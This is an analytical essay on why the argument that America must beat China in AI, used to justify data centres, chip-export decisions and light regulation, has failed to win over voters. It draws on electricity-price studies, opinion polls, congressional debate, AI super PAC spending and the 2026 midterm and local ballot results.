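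People who think data centres raise their power bills have mostly been wrong for the past decade. Suppose a power company spends $100 million a year on its grid and sells a billion kilowatt-hours, so each kilowatt-hour has to cover 10 cents of grid costs. If a data centre buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours and the grid can carry them, the grid cost falls to 8 cents per kilowatt-hour for everyone. If the company has to spend an extra $50 million a year on new lines to supply it, the cost rises to 12 cents.

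Until recently, the first case, in which new demand lowers prices, was more common. According to the American Public Power Association's summary of research by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, inflation-adjusted electricity prices fell in the states where demand grew most between 2019 and 2024. The laboratory's explanation is roughly that fixed costs were spread over more demand.

That could be misleading if companies build data centres where power is cheap. EPRI, a research institute funded by power companies, accounts for this in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) with an instrumental variable, a statistical technique that isolates the part of data-centre growth unrelated to local prices. It estimates that every 10% increase in data-centre capacity lowered household electricity prices by about 0.4% between 2015 and 2024.

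Utility Dive (2026) reports that residential electricity rates have risen 33% since 2019, although average retail prices for all customers are only 3% higher after inflation. Households pay the full increase, and those living near a new data centre may well blame it for a rise that is largely general inflation.

She may be right to worry about the next few years, though. EPRI's researchers warn that a supply shortage could reverse their result. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* cites a projection that data centres will use 9% to 17% of American electricity by 2030, up from about 4.5% in 2024. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the consultancy E3, notes that the Berkeley result doesn't hold for PJM, the grid that runs from New Jersey to northern Illinois and includes Virginia's huge cluster of data centres. It also cites a Georgia Tech working paper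 that found a small rise in rates in some counties after their first data centre arrived.

The most worrying forecast comes from *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which models 371 announced projects in Texas. In one representative case, household electricity would cost 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour, or about $16 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Roughly two-thirds of the increase comes from higher wholesale prices, because data centres compete with everyone else for the same power. New gas plants near the data centres would cut the increase to 0.92 cents. Companies may not build everything they announce, so the true figure could be lower.

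The best objection to this explanation is that few people mention their bills unless a pollster brings them up. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% of whom opposed data centres in their communities. Asked for reasons in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, 13% a broad distrust of AI and the industry, and only 10% utility costs. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit posts opposing data centres, found that the largest group of posts (43%) was about water and electricity, but described them as scarce resources that communities were losing unfairly rather than simply as items on a bill.

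Local costs clearly matter, but most of the opposition would probably remain even with a discount on electricity. Some of the gains are local too. In The Washington Times, Lilla Nora Kiss, a fellow at the National Association of Scholars, cites research that private employment rises by 4% to 5% over five to six years in counties that get their first large data centre.

### Distrust of the people making the argument

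People tend to discount an argument when the speaker profits from it or doesn't act as though it were true. If distrust of the speaker is the problem, the race argument should persuade more people when it comes from someone with nothing to gain, and fewer after they learn that its promoters have been helping China.

They could learn that from the government's own records. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip, which companies use to train and run advanced AI, to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25% cut for the American government. The Commerce Department then replaced its presumption against such sales with case-by-case review. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies then asked to send China 3.4 million AI chips, and that the department approved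 more than 879,000.

Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military backing, and they account for 31% of the total. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a report that the official in charge, Jeffrey Kessler, pushed staff to approve sales, sometimes over other agencies' objections.

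Kessler told the committee in July that shipments of the approved chips had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). However, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips and related products to China in the quarter that ended in October.

Selling advanced chips to China is hard to reconcile with what officials tell the public. If a lead of about seven months justifies looser rules and data centres near people's homes, it is odd to sell China the equipment it is shortest of. Saif Khan, who worked on technology policy in Biden's White House, estimated that the new rule would allow the sale of about two million advanced chips, which together have as much computing power as a typical American AI company.

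Sacks defends selling advanced chips to China on the grounds that it discourages Chinese chipmakers from redoubling their efforts to catch up with Nvidia and its American rival AMD (Liberal.gr's *Η Nvidia δεν έχει πωλήσει ακόμα τα τσιπ N200 στην Κίνα*). Nvidia says that sales to vetted customers support American jobs, and that critics of the policy are unintentionally helping foreign competitors (Liberal.gr's *ΗΠΑ*). Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in April that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026)). The US government still bars the export of Nvidia's better chips, the Blackwell and Rubin generations.

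This defence fits Sacks's own definition of winning, but not a race to build the most powerful AI first, which is what most people probably have in mind. Events have also weakened Sacks's reasoning. Beijing restricted imports of the H200 because it wants to depend less on American technology (Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*), so the sales evidently didn't remove China's wish to make its own chips. In November Nvidia stopped shipping the H200. The same week the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using Nvidia's chips remotely through data centres in other countries (The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*).

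In a poll published on 23 November by Demand Progress, a progressive group that campaigns against corporate power, 64% of voters wanted to pause Nvidia's chip sales to China and 15% didn't. Common Dreams' *New Poll* (2026) reports that the group also asked about government investigations of Nvidia, Huang and Trump, which suggests it was looking for results critical of them. The timing probably increased support for a pause too, because Huang had resigned that month after allegations of an affair with an alleged Chinese spy, and the House committee had just released its figures.

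However, two polls from before the scandal had similar results. In May, American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank that wants to ban all AI chip sales to China, gave 1,000 registered voters the arguments for and against such sales. Fifty-eight percent wanted to prohibit all sales, 33% would allow only less advanced chips, and 9% would allow the best. In June, the AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) reported that 64% of likely voters wanted to restrict chip sales when national security required it, while 25% preferred to maximise exports. All three sponsors want tighter controls, but they come from different political camps.

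In these polls, concern about China leads people to support restricting companies, while advocates of the race argument use the same concern to argue for leaving companies alone. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, two-thirds of voters ranked keeping powerful AI away from America's adversaries above accelerating innovation, while 21% put innovation first. Many people apparently take the rivalry seriously and conclude that the government should control what Nvidia may sell.

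None of this shows that the chip sales made anyone distrust the race argument. Most people have probably never heard of the H200. Polls offer better evidence that people distrust those making the argument in general. In AP-NORC's September poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, and about four in ten trusted neither party on the subject, the Los Angeles Times reports. Blue Rose Research found similar distrust of industry leaders' economic promises. A poll in Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) suggests that voters hold the industry's money against candidates who take it, more than they do money from AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby.

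But distrust of the messengers can't explain why the race argument does worse than other arguments for the same data centres. The Rainey Center had voters choose between arguments that all came from the same pollster, and the arms-race argument still did much worse than the one about jobs. Something about the argument itself must have put people off.

### A competitor rather than an enemy

A lead over China might justify almost any sacrifice if China is an enemy, but if it is a competitor, the lead is worth roughly the business it brings in. If fewer Americans think of China as an enemy, fewer should be willing to make sacrifices to beat it, and the groups whose views of China have softened most should care least about winning.

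American voters have become less hostile to China, according to surveys by Third Way, a centre-left think tank. *Shifting into High Gear* (Sagatelova and Becker, 2025) reports that the share of voters who called China an enemy fell from 36% in 2023 to 29% in 2025, while the share who preferred cooperation to confrontation rose from 32% to 52%. *Americans Want to Outperform China, Not Fight It* (Sagatelova and Guha, 2026) reports that the shift has held, with 69% of voters now wanting to work with China where the two countries' interests align.

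Pew asks all adults whether China is an enemy, a competitor or a partner. Silver and Clancy (2026), in *Americans’ views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years*, give the share who answered "enemy":

| Date | All adults | Republicans and leaners | Democrats and leaners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | 25% | 42% | 12% |
| Spring 2023 | 38% | 53% | 27% |
| Spring 2024 | 42% | 59% | 28% |
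| Spring 2025 | 33% | 45% | 22% |
| January 2026 | 28% | 44% | 14% |

The share has fallen considerably since 2024, but it was even lower in spring 2022. Hostility to China may therefore rise and fall with events, and the race argument could appeal to more people again after the next crisis.

Younger Americans are less likely to see China as an enemy. Only 20% of adults under 50 do, compared with 38% of older adults. The gap is widest among Republicans, at 32% of those under 50 and 55% of those older. Younger people also care much less about leading in AI, as this explanation predicts. In the American Compass poll, 31% of Generation Z voters, born from 1997 onwards, said that winning the AI race was important, although the poll included only 122 of them. YouGov's *How Americans view US-China relations* shows a similar divide over Taiwan. It reports that 51% of people aged 65 and over want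 America to take a strong stand to protect the island, compared with 21% of those under 30.

People's priorities for China policy have also become more practical. Voters in Third Way's 2026 survey put jobs, supply chains and the theft of intellectual property first, and military alliances and human rights last. An advertisement showing the man in front of the tanks near Tiananmen Square may therefore not appeal to what they care about most. But the evidence is mixed. In a poll that Napolitan News Service (2026) published the same day as Third Way's memo, more voters called human rights very important for Trump to discuss in Beijing than any other topic.

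A defender of the race argument can point out that countries can race without being enemies. Sixty percent of adults told Pew that China is a competitor, and 71% still have an unfavourable opinion of it. The Reagan Foundation's *National Defense Survey* (2025) reports that Americans see China as the greatest external threat to their country. People who have become less wary of China on trade may still be wary of it on AI. In YouGov's poll, more people wanted a closer relationship with China than a more distant one (35% to 15%), but 53% said American companies shouldn't share AI research with Chinese ones, and only 10% said they should.

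Softening views of China also don't explain why so many Republicans are reluctant. The share of Republicans who call China an enemy barely changed between 2025 and 2026, yet about half of Republicans would oppose a data centre in their community, and about half think AI is developing too fast. A more relaxed view of China probably makes people harder to persuade of the extreme version of the argument, that nothing else matters if China wins, but it leaves the ordinary wish to come first largely intact.

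### Fear of AI whoever builds it

Some people fear AI itself, so hearing that their own country will build it doesn't reassure them much. A model that could escape human control could do so in California as well as in Hangzhou. If this explanation is right, the people most afraid of AI should also be the most willing to let China get ahead.

In September 2026 Amodei called for a slower pace, and Altman and Musk agreed, which gave some support to people who think AI is moving too fast. Two years earlier, the American Edge Project's coffee seller had complained about politicians who create "unnecessary fear about AI". That complaint is harder to make when the people who build AI are raising the fear themselves. But the executives don't seem to have alarmed many more people, since about as many thought AI was moving too fast in late September as in February.

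The best objection to the idea that fear of AI settles the matter comes from a September Politico poll. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Yet the public was split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries to reduce that risk. If fear were decisive, nearly all of the 63% should have accepted falling behind. Trump's voters in particular prioritized keeping the lead.

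Someone could consistently give these answers if they think extinction is possible but very unlikely, or doubt that an American slowdown would prevent it if China carried on. Fear of AI can even strengthen the case against China, since people would especially want to keep a dangerous technology from a government they distrust. American Compass asked voters who would ban some or all chip exports for their best reason. Among those who wanted a total ban, 44% chose the danger of AI, particularly in the hands of an authoritarian regime, while fewer chose being in a race and needing the biggest possible lead.

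Fear of AI weighs against the race argument but does not reliably outweigh it. Its effect is also hard to separate from that of people's feelings about China. Adults under 30 are more worried about the speed of AI than those over 60, and younger adults are also less hostile to China. Either difference could explain why young people care so little about winning the race.

### "They're doing it, so we have to do it"

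Stephanie Stewart, the Utah teacher who objected to this reasoning when she spoke to the Associated Press, regularly uses AI to create assignments and doubts that Democrats would handle it any better than Trump has. She isn't against AI, but she seems to reject using China's actions to decide what America should do.

People can understand the race argument in two ways. If a rival cyclist trains for six hours a day, you may have to do the same. If the rival takes drugs, you may lose by staying clean, but that doesn't make it right to take them. People who think fast AI development is like hard training will find the race argument natural. People who think it exposes children or workers to harm they never agreed to will find it closer to doping, and they may not care how many rivals are doing it. If many people hold this second view, evidence that China is cutting corners shouldn't make them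 more willing to do the same.

Defenders of the race argument can reply that the world will be worse, including for Stewart's pupils, if America holds back and China doesn't. This is a claim about consequences, not a claim that China's behaviour makes haste right. To answer it, Stewart would have to deny that China would gain much by racing, or insist that a country shouldn't do certain things even to avoid a bad outcome. Her few sentences don't show which she believes.

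Surveys give only indirect evidence of how many people agree with her. In American Compass's poll, 25% of voters chose the answer that AI is not a "race" because everyone benefits from technological progress, as did 35% of Democrats and 35% of Generation Z. But denying that there is a race is different from accepting that there is one and refusing to take part. In National Security Action's *American Public Opinion on Trump’s Approach to China* (2025), 70% of voters were more concerned about tensions that could escalate into conflict than about failing to stand up to China. That suggests many people see danger in matching a rival's every move, though the question wasn't about AI.

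### The case that the argument is sound but badly explained

Supporters of the race argument think it fails to persuade because the public hasn't understood it. Kiss makes this case in *The Washington Times*. She begins with graduating students at the University of Arizona, who repeatedly jeered Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, when he spoke about AI. She thinks China "could hardly ask for more" than young Americans who treat AI as something to resist, because their hostility becomes political pressure to slow down. She cites estimates that China is three to six months behind, and believes America could lose its lead if it hesitates even briefly. In her view, the students would then have to live with AI built for surveillance and censorship.

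Kiss concedes that the two main fears, about jobs and household bills, have some truth to them, but she argues that the evidence doesn't support the most alarming conclusions. Unemployment was 4.3% in April, and research on recent graduates found no clear sign that AI alone caused their difficulties. She thinks America can enforce competition law and demand affordable energy without giving up its lead.

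If she is right, better information should win people over, and there is some evidence that it can. The industry-funded TechNet poll from November 2025 found that 69% of voters were already concerned that other countries were moving faster on AI, so advocates can appeal to an existing concern. When Third Way tested ways to persuade voters to compete with China in clean energy, neutral facts about how much China was investing produced the biggest change. Messages that China dominated the industry or was "already winning" did worse, perhaps because people found them vague and discouraging. Advocates of the race argument may be making the same mistake when they warn that America is about to lose.

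Facts about a rival may increase support for something people already like but do little for something they dislike. 72% of Third Way's respondents already wanted America to build more clean technology, whereas only a third of Americans like the rapid building of data centres. The conservative Washington Examiner's *Blaming China won’t save the Republican Party from an anti-AI voter revolt* (2026) suggests that the problem may be the product rather than its public relations.

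Kiss's claim that hostility to AI helps China is more convincing if the competition is over who uses AI most widely, because a public that refuses to use it is a serious handicap. Klaassen and McDonald would agree, though their remedy is to earn people's trust. If the competition is to build the best model, hostility matters only if it leads to laws that slow the labs down, and the labs have advanced quickly through several years of bad polls.

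### Direct tests and circumstantial evidence

The explanation that has been tested most directly is that people need to hear more about China. America's New Majority Project tested it in a before-and-after survey, which had no control group. The pollsters concluded that the Chinese threat softens support for restrictions, but that rapid development remains a minority position. Explaining the argument better would therefore probably help, but there is no sign that it would be enough.

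Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 experiment partly tested the explanation based on fear, but its warnings were about an arms race, not a machine out of control. It also comes closest to testing whether the messenger matters, since the warning that quoted Musk had a clear effect and the one that quoted Stephen Hawking didn't. But neither man was selling chips, so a proper test of distrust would give people the same argument from, say, an Nvidia executive and a retired general, and tell some of them about Nvidia's chip sales to China.

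Economists have carefully tested whether data centres raise electricity bills, but nobody appears to have tested whether concern about bills turns people against the race argument. A pollster could test this by telling a random half of the sample that the data centre's owner would pay for all its own power and grid connections. The University of Virginia's experiment gives some reason to expect a modest effect, because its participants judged data centres mainly by what they thought of the AI industry.

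The evidence on changing views of China is only correlational. The groups that are less hostile to China also care less about winning, but they differ from other groups in age, party and how much the pace of AI worries them. The idea that people reject the inference from a rival's conduct has the least evidence, just one teacher's remark and a few loosely related polls. Researchers could test it cheaply by telling one group that China has dropped a particular safety rule and another that China has kept it, then asking both whether America should drop its own. If the two groups gave the same answer, that would suggest many people share Stewart's view.

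## How the argument fared with lawmakers and voters

Members of Congress need much less persuading than the public that America is in a race with China. At a hearing in January 2026, Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said that the country "is in an AI arms race with China". Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* reported that such remarks had become routine. At another hearing that month, Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, worried that "we just keep saying it" and asked what strategies lawmakers had.

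Senator Ted Cruz told a Senate hearing in the autumn of 2016 that ceding leadership in AI to China, Russia and other governments could have grave implications for national security. China had not yet published its plan to lead the world in AI.

### The same race, opposite bills

Republicans in Congress mostly use the race with China to argue for lighter rules and faster building. Guthrie's committee was working on a bill that would let the president waive some environmental requirements for refineries that process critical minerals, which chipmakers need. Andy Barr, another Kentucky Republican, told a House Foreign Affairs hearing that America was close to losing the race because China was building coal-fired power plants, and he called for America to produce more coal.

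Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said in January that there seemed to be "an overwhelming consensus that America must lead the AI race", and that Trump was giving away the lead by using export controls as a bargaining chip in tariff talks. Meeks has a bill to restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Lawmakers have therefore used the race to justify both freeing American companies from a rule, in the refinery bill, and imposing one on them, in the Meeks bill.

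The parties don't divide consistently on chips, however. The Foreign Affairs Committee has also approved a bill that would require certain chips to have a way to verify their location, in case someone diverts them to China. Its Republican chairman, Brian Mast, said the bill was about "winning the AI arms race". Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the competition is real but that politicians use the race narrative "to unlock" policies that should be judged on their own merits.

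Lawmakers can also accept that there is a race with China and still refuse what its advocates ask for. The 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, which its supporters defended by citing China, passed the House. But according to Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, all but one Senate Republican joined every Democrat in opposing it. Some opponents of a moratorium had reasons unrelated to AI. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, objected to a later attempt, arguing that states should be free to make their own laws "on AI and anything else". Still, the Senate vote suggests that fear of China was not decisive for these senators.

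Senior congressional staff don't expect the race with China to win many votes either. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked them to pick the three issues that would matter most to voters in the midterms. Ninety-three percent picked inflation and the cost of living, 23% picked national security and foreign policy, and 6% picked AI and data centres. Republican staff picked national security more often than Democratic staff did (29% to 16%), but few in either party picked AI. This suggests that members of Congress use the race argument mainly to persuade one another.

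### Leading the Future

Leading the Future made the best-funded attempt to elect candidates who agree with the industry. It is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with the candidates it helps. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman backed its launch in August 2025, and it had raised $125 million by the end of that year.

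*AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes the network's several arms. Think Big supports Democrats, and American Mission supports Republicans. A nonprofit, Build American AI, can run issue ads without naming its donors. The network is modeled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group that spent heavily in 2024 to reward friendly candidates and punish hostile ones.

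Josh Vlasto, one of the network's two leaders, made its case to Weigel in November 2025. Vlasto said AI could create jobs and improve healthcare and education, but someone would have to protect children, privacy and intellectual property along the way. Vlasto then asked who people would rather have in control of that process, "The United States or China?"

That question is easy to answer but doesn't help much in choosing a member of Congress. The group's first target was Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman whose RAISE Act requires new safety standards for AI. Bores wanted an American state to regulate American companies, so someone who would much rather have the United States in control than China could consistently vote for him.

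Bores was running in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan and wasn't near the front when Leading the Future attacked. The attention helped Bores at first. The network eventually spent about $8 million against Bores, while Public First, a rival group that favours regulation and has Anthropic's backing, spent $15 million in support, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Micah Lasher won the primary in June, leading Bores 39% to 35% with 85% of the vote counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026).

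Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but its money is a poor explanation, because the side that spent nearly twice as much on the same dispute lost. The retiring congressman had also chosen Lasher as a successor, and the field included Kennedy. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) cautions against reading the result as a triumph for industry money or as a warning to other candidates who favour AI safety. The result shows even less about China, because it doesn't separate voters who were worried about Beijing from those who simply preferred Lasher.

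### A good record in safe seats

The network did well in other primaries. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* lists victories in North Carolina and Illinois, and four candidates in Texas who won or reached a runoff. Several candidates it backed later were already ahead. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026) reports, for example, that the network supported Trump-endorsed front-runners for Senate in Louisiana and Oklahoma.

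By November, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates supported by the industry's group had won, with two races still uncalled. Public First won 10 of 17. Many of the industry group's candidates were in safe seats, so its much higher win rate doesn't show that it had more influence. A fund that supported 40 candidates who were certain to win and eight who needed its help could lose all eight of those races and still report that 83% of its candidates won, without having changed any results.

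The network's candidates did badly in the closer races. Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana both lost in November, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Each had more than $500,000 of support from American Mission. Darline Graham, a Republican senator, also lost in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points. The network and a closely linked group had put more than $4 million into that race.

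The two main AI networks also spent little on the general election. An analysis by The Intercept, summarised by HR NEWS, found that they had put $50.7 million into primaries, and that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The Intercept says they pulled back when they saw how the public felt about AI and data centres. Leading the Future says, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, that money goes further in primaries, where it can make a candidate's name known. Both explanations could be true, and focusing on primaries would make sense even for a popular industry.

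### What the advocates chose to talk about

A campaign with $125 million can afford to find out what voters like, so its choice of message is evidence of what they like. A few days after Vlasto's remark about China, the network's nonprofit began running a 30-second advertisement aimed at policymakers. According to Weigel, its message was that lawmakers should protect children, jobs and intellectual property by setting AI standards that let American companies win. The advertisement still appealed to winning, but it put people's fears about AI itself first.

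The network's public statements during the campaign were similar. Zac Moffatt, its other leader, told Fox News that its candidates understood the need for a national framework and would bring "a stronger, more prosperous future". In September 2026, when the group announced advertising for Republican Senate candidates, Moffatt spoke of continuing to lead the world in AI through policies that "protect workers, families, and communities". The statement didn't mention China, although Republicans are the voters most likely to care about beating it.

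This evidence is only suggestive. A press statement isn't an advertisement, and one advertisement for policymakers can't represent all the group's television and mail advertising. Counting the group's advertisements by subject would settle the matter. Campaigns also attack opponents on whatever issues are likely to hurt them, which may have nothing to do with why the donors spent the money.

Trump seems to use the race argument when the question is how fast the country should develop AI, and to promise money when the question is whether a town should accept a data centre. *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm* (Levy, 2026) reports that in August 2026 he said a mayor or governor with the chance of a big data centre should want it because the jobs and the taxes were "enormous". A few weeks later, when reporters asked him about slowing AI down, he talked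 about winning instead.

Few, if any, candidates in 2026 appear to have asked voters to accept data centres in order to beat China. Dan Cassino, who runs the Fairleigh Dickinson University poll, told Roll Call that the narrative of a race with China might rouse Republicans and make data centres "more palatable". But he added that politicians had offered a similar bargain over the war in Iran, with higher energy prices in return for national security. He said voters mostly weren't accepting it.

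Few Republicans seem to have wanted to make this argument. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, had called the state "the epicenter of AI development", then tried to clamp down on data centres late in the campaign. In Wisconsin, the Republican candidate for governor pushed the Democrat, David Crowley, into taking a harder line on data centres. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, and Democrats outspent Republicans by more than three to one, according to the Associated Press' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*. Voters therefore heard a lot about data centres, mostly from Democrats, but probably very little about why a lead over China might justify having one nearby.

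### The local votes of November 3

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Other trackers define the measures differently, and the polling firm Redbud Consulting counted 47 in 12 states. Restrictions had passed in 44 of the 45 where the vote count was complete.

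Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, while Urbana, Hubbard and several other towns banned all data centres. Elsewhere people voted for moratoriums, for a right to approve projects first, or only to advise their officials. One Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

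The industry's only win was a small one. Voters in Harwood rejected a measure that would have required the local government to hold public hearings before approving large industrial projects such as 100-megawatt data centres, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. A person could vote against that requirement without wanting a data centre.

These results are one-sided, but few people took part. Slade, Stockton and colleagues, in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, count 265,967 votes on the local measures, 77% of them for restrictions. If about 110 million people voted nationally, roughly as many as in 2022, only about one voter in 400 voted on one of these measures. The towns weren't a random sample either. More than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers*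 (2026), so they tended to appear where opponents had already organised. National polls are better evidence that most people don't want a data centre nearby, but the local results show that opponents nearly always win when they force a vote.

### A vote against a data centre and a vote against leading China

None of these measures was about whether America should lead the world in AI. A resident of Hubbard can vote for a ban and hope that the company builds in Wyoming, one of the states where the Associated Press found more support. If 100 towns each want America to have plenty of data centres but would prefer them to be built in the other 99, all 100 might pass a ban. The country would then get none, although no town wanted it to fall behind.

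A defender of the race argument can fairly cite this example to show that local votes are a bad guide to what the public wants for the country. But in the same example, public agreement is of limited use to the people making the argument, because the towns all accept that America should lead and this doesn't change what they allow.

In the August survey described by Talking Points Memo, the reasons people gave for opposing data centres also had little to do with China. People can worry about water or noise without rejecting the race argument, and some opponents may never have connected data centres with the race.

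The votes are evidence against the fifth premise, that the domestic burdens are worth bearing, or at least against the idea that people will bear them when asked. But most of these voters had no particular reason to believe that their own town's refusal would make America lose its lead. A fairer test would be a ballot measure in which one side spent heavily to tell people that refusal would have that effect.

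### What the exit polls can show

The exit poll carried by CNN covered far more people and is better evidence of national opinion. Of the voters polled, 23% called AI and data centres crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor. The cost of living was crucial or a major factor for 89%.

News outlets drew different conclusions from figures like these. Many led with the 56% who called AI and data centres crucial or major, a figure that Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* takes from NBC. The Associated Press's own poll found that about a quarter of voters called AI data centres crucial, close to CNN's 23%, and the AP concluded that the issue was "not a particularly motivating" one. The outlets differed mostly over whether to count people who said "major".

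By CNN's figures, 89% of voters rated the cost of living crucial or major and 56% said the same of AI and data centres, so at least 45% must have said it of both. That is at least four-fifths of those who gave AI a high rating. Very few people can have voted on AI while thinking that prices hardly mattered, and many may have thought data centres were helping to push prices up. Jamil Davis, who organises for Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Capital B that people on their doorsteps almost always brought up utility bills and data centres.

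The exit poll also let voters rate each issue separately, so it only loosely measures which issues mattered most to them. It also combined AI and data centres into one issue. Carol, the retired school secretary, could truthfully have called AI and data centres a major factor because she blames them for her electricity bill, while still wanting America to stay ahead of China. A voter who wanted to build faster could have given the same answer.

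It is even harder to tell whether data centres changed who won. Democrats took both chambers of Congress, and many of them had campaigned for restrictions. Sherrod Brown, who regained a Senate seat in Ohio, called the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". A memo by the Republicans' Senate campaign committee called data centres "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck", according to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (2026). The committee wanted Husted to win, so it had no reason to exaggerate the strength of Brown's best issue, though it might have liked to blame something other than the party.

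A Newsweek analysis found that the lawmakers who had most strongly supported building data centres faster were the most likely to lose (Edwards, 2026, *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*). But if those lawmakers were mostly Republicans, they would have lost more often in a Democratic year whatever their views on data centres. The researchers behind the August survey did account for party, as well as ideology and demographics, and still found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic. This is better evidence, but it concerns people's intentions before the election, and someone who had decided to vote Democratic may have adopted the party's view of data centres afterwards.

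Many voters clearly didn't choose candidates based on data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area and that Republicans still voted predominantly for Republican candidates. According to the Associated Press, Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security consultancy 10a Labs, found that 32 of 34 winning governors supported stronger regulation or restrictions. This doesn't establish a mandate, because nobody gave the matching figure for the losers. If most of them supported restrictions too, voters had little choice on the issue.

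### From beating China to paying the electric bill

Advocates had begun to change their message well before the election. In March 2026, eight months after the Action Plan's "Build, Baby, Build!", the White House published a legislative framework that acknowledged people's worries about their electricity bills. The administration also got technology companies, governors and utilities to sign a "ratepayer protection pledge" that data centres would cover their own costs, and required data centres to pay an energy dividend to local communities. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* calls this "too little, too late" to change voters' minds.

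OpenAI, which had tied nearly every request to China in March 2025, changed even more. Two days after the midterms, it published a list of commitments to the communities where it builds and asked federal, state and local lawmakers for "clear rules for how the industry builds". The same week, the Data Center Coalition, an industry association, warned in comments to the Associated Press that moratoriums would cause towns to miss out on tax revenue and payments from technology companies.

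The new message is logically stronger than the old one. If developers really pay for their own power, people have less to accept for the sake of a lead over China, and even someone who cares only slightly about that lead may agree. The message won't satisfy people who object to data centres' noise or water use, or to AI itself. A pledge is also weaker than a law, and Crowley, now Wisconsin's governor-elect, is considering rules to protect households from data centres' energy costs, along with a requirement for community support.

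Trump has continued to apply pressure, however. Days after the midterms, he threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres overseas, where they wouldn't have to persuade any American town to accept them.

### How much the argument needs the public

Much of the agenda behind the race argument has gone ahead without public support. Trump could sign an executive order against state AI laws and let Nvidia sell chips to China without asking voters. Keeping federal regulation light is even easier, because Congress only has to do nothing. The Associated Press expects that Trump could stall a federal crackdown even with Democrats in control of Congress.

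Construction has continued as well, and a company that meets resistance in one county can usually try another. Levy reports that five large technology companies expected to spend more than $700 billion on American data centres in 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected to bring 38 gigawatts into use by 2027.

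The argument may have been aimed at the right audience. If its purpose is to persuade a president, some committee chairmen and the officials who issue permits, it doesn't matter much that ordinary voters are unmoved. Abiri and other critics of the argument would say its flaw is that it can succeed without persuading the public.

But the industry still needs public support for some of what it wants. The moratorium on state AI laws needed Senate approval and didn't get it. Data centres need land, water and a grid connection, and state and local officials have a say over all three. Texas, Georgia and Ohio have more than 40% of the country's planned data-centre capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *The Election Day Revolt That Threatens America’s AI Boom*. All three states have just elected Democratic governors who promised to restrict or pause construction.

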